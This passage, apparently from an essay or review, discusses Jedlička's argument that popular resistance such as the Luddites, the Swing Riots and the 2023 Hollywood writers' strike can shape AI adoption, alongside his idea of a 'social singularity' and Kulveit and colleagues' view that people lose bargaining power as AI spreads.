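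He supports his argument with the Luddites and the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He says the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, though. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, concluded that the Swing rioters were remarkably effective, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

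The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, another of his examples, fits both sides of the dispute. The writers won a rule that studios could not require them to use AI, so resistance changed how an industry adopted the technology. But they won it by refusing to write while the studios still needed their scripts, which is the kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

Jedlička also introduces the idea of a "social singularity", an upheaval caused by people's expectation of a technological singularity, the point at which advances in AI transform society. The upheaval could come before the technology exists. People might, for example, ban the most advanced systems and so prevent the technological singularity they feared. He does not claim to know when the upheaval would happen or who would win. He accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a sudden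 revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those already in power.

Conflict can act as either negative or positive feedback on the adoption of AI. Protests might persuade a parliament to tax AI or keep human police. They might also frighten a government into buying surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, which would make the next protest less likely to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues list the wish for greater control among the reasons states would adopt AI.
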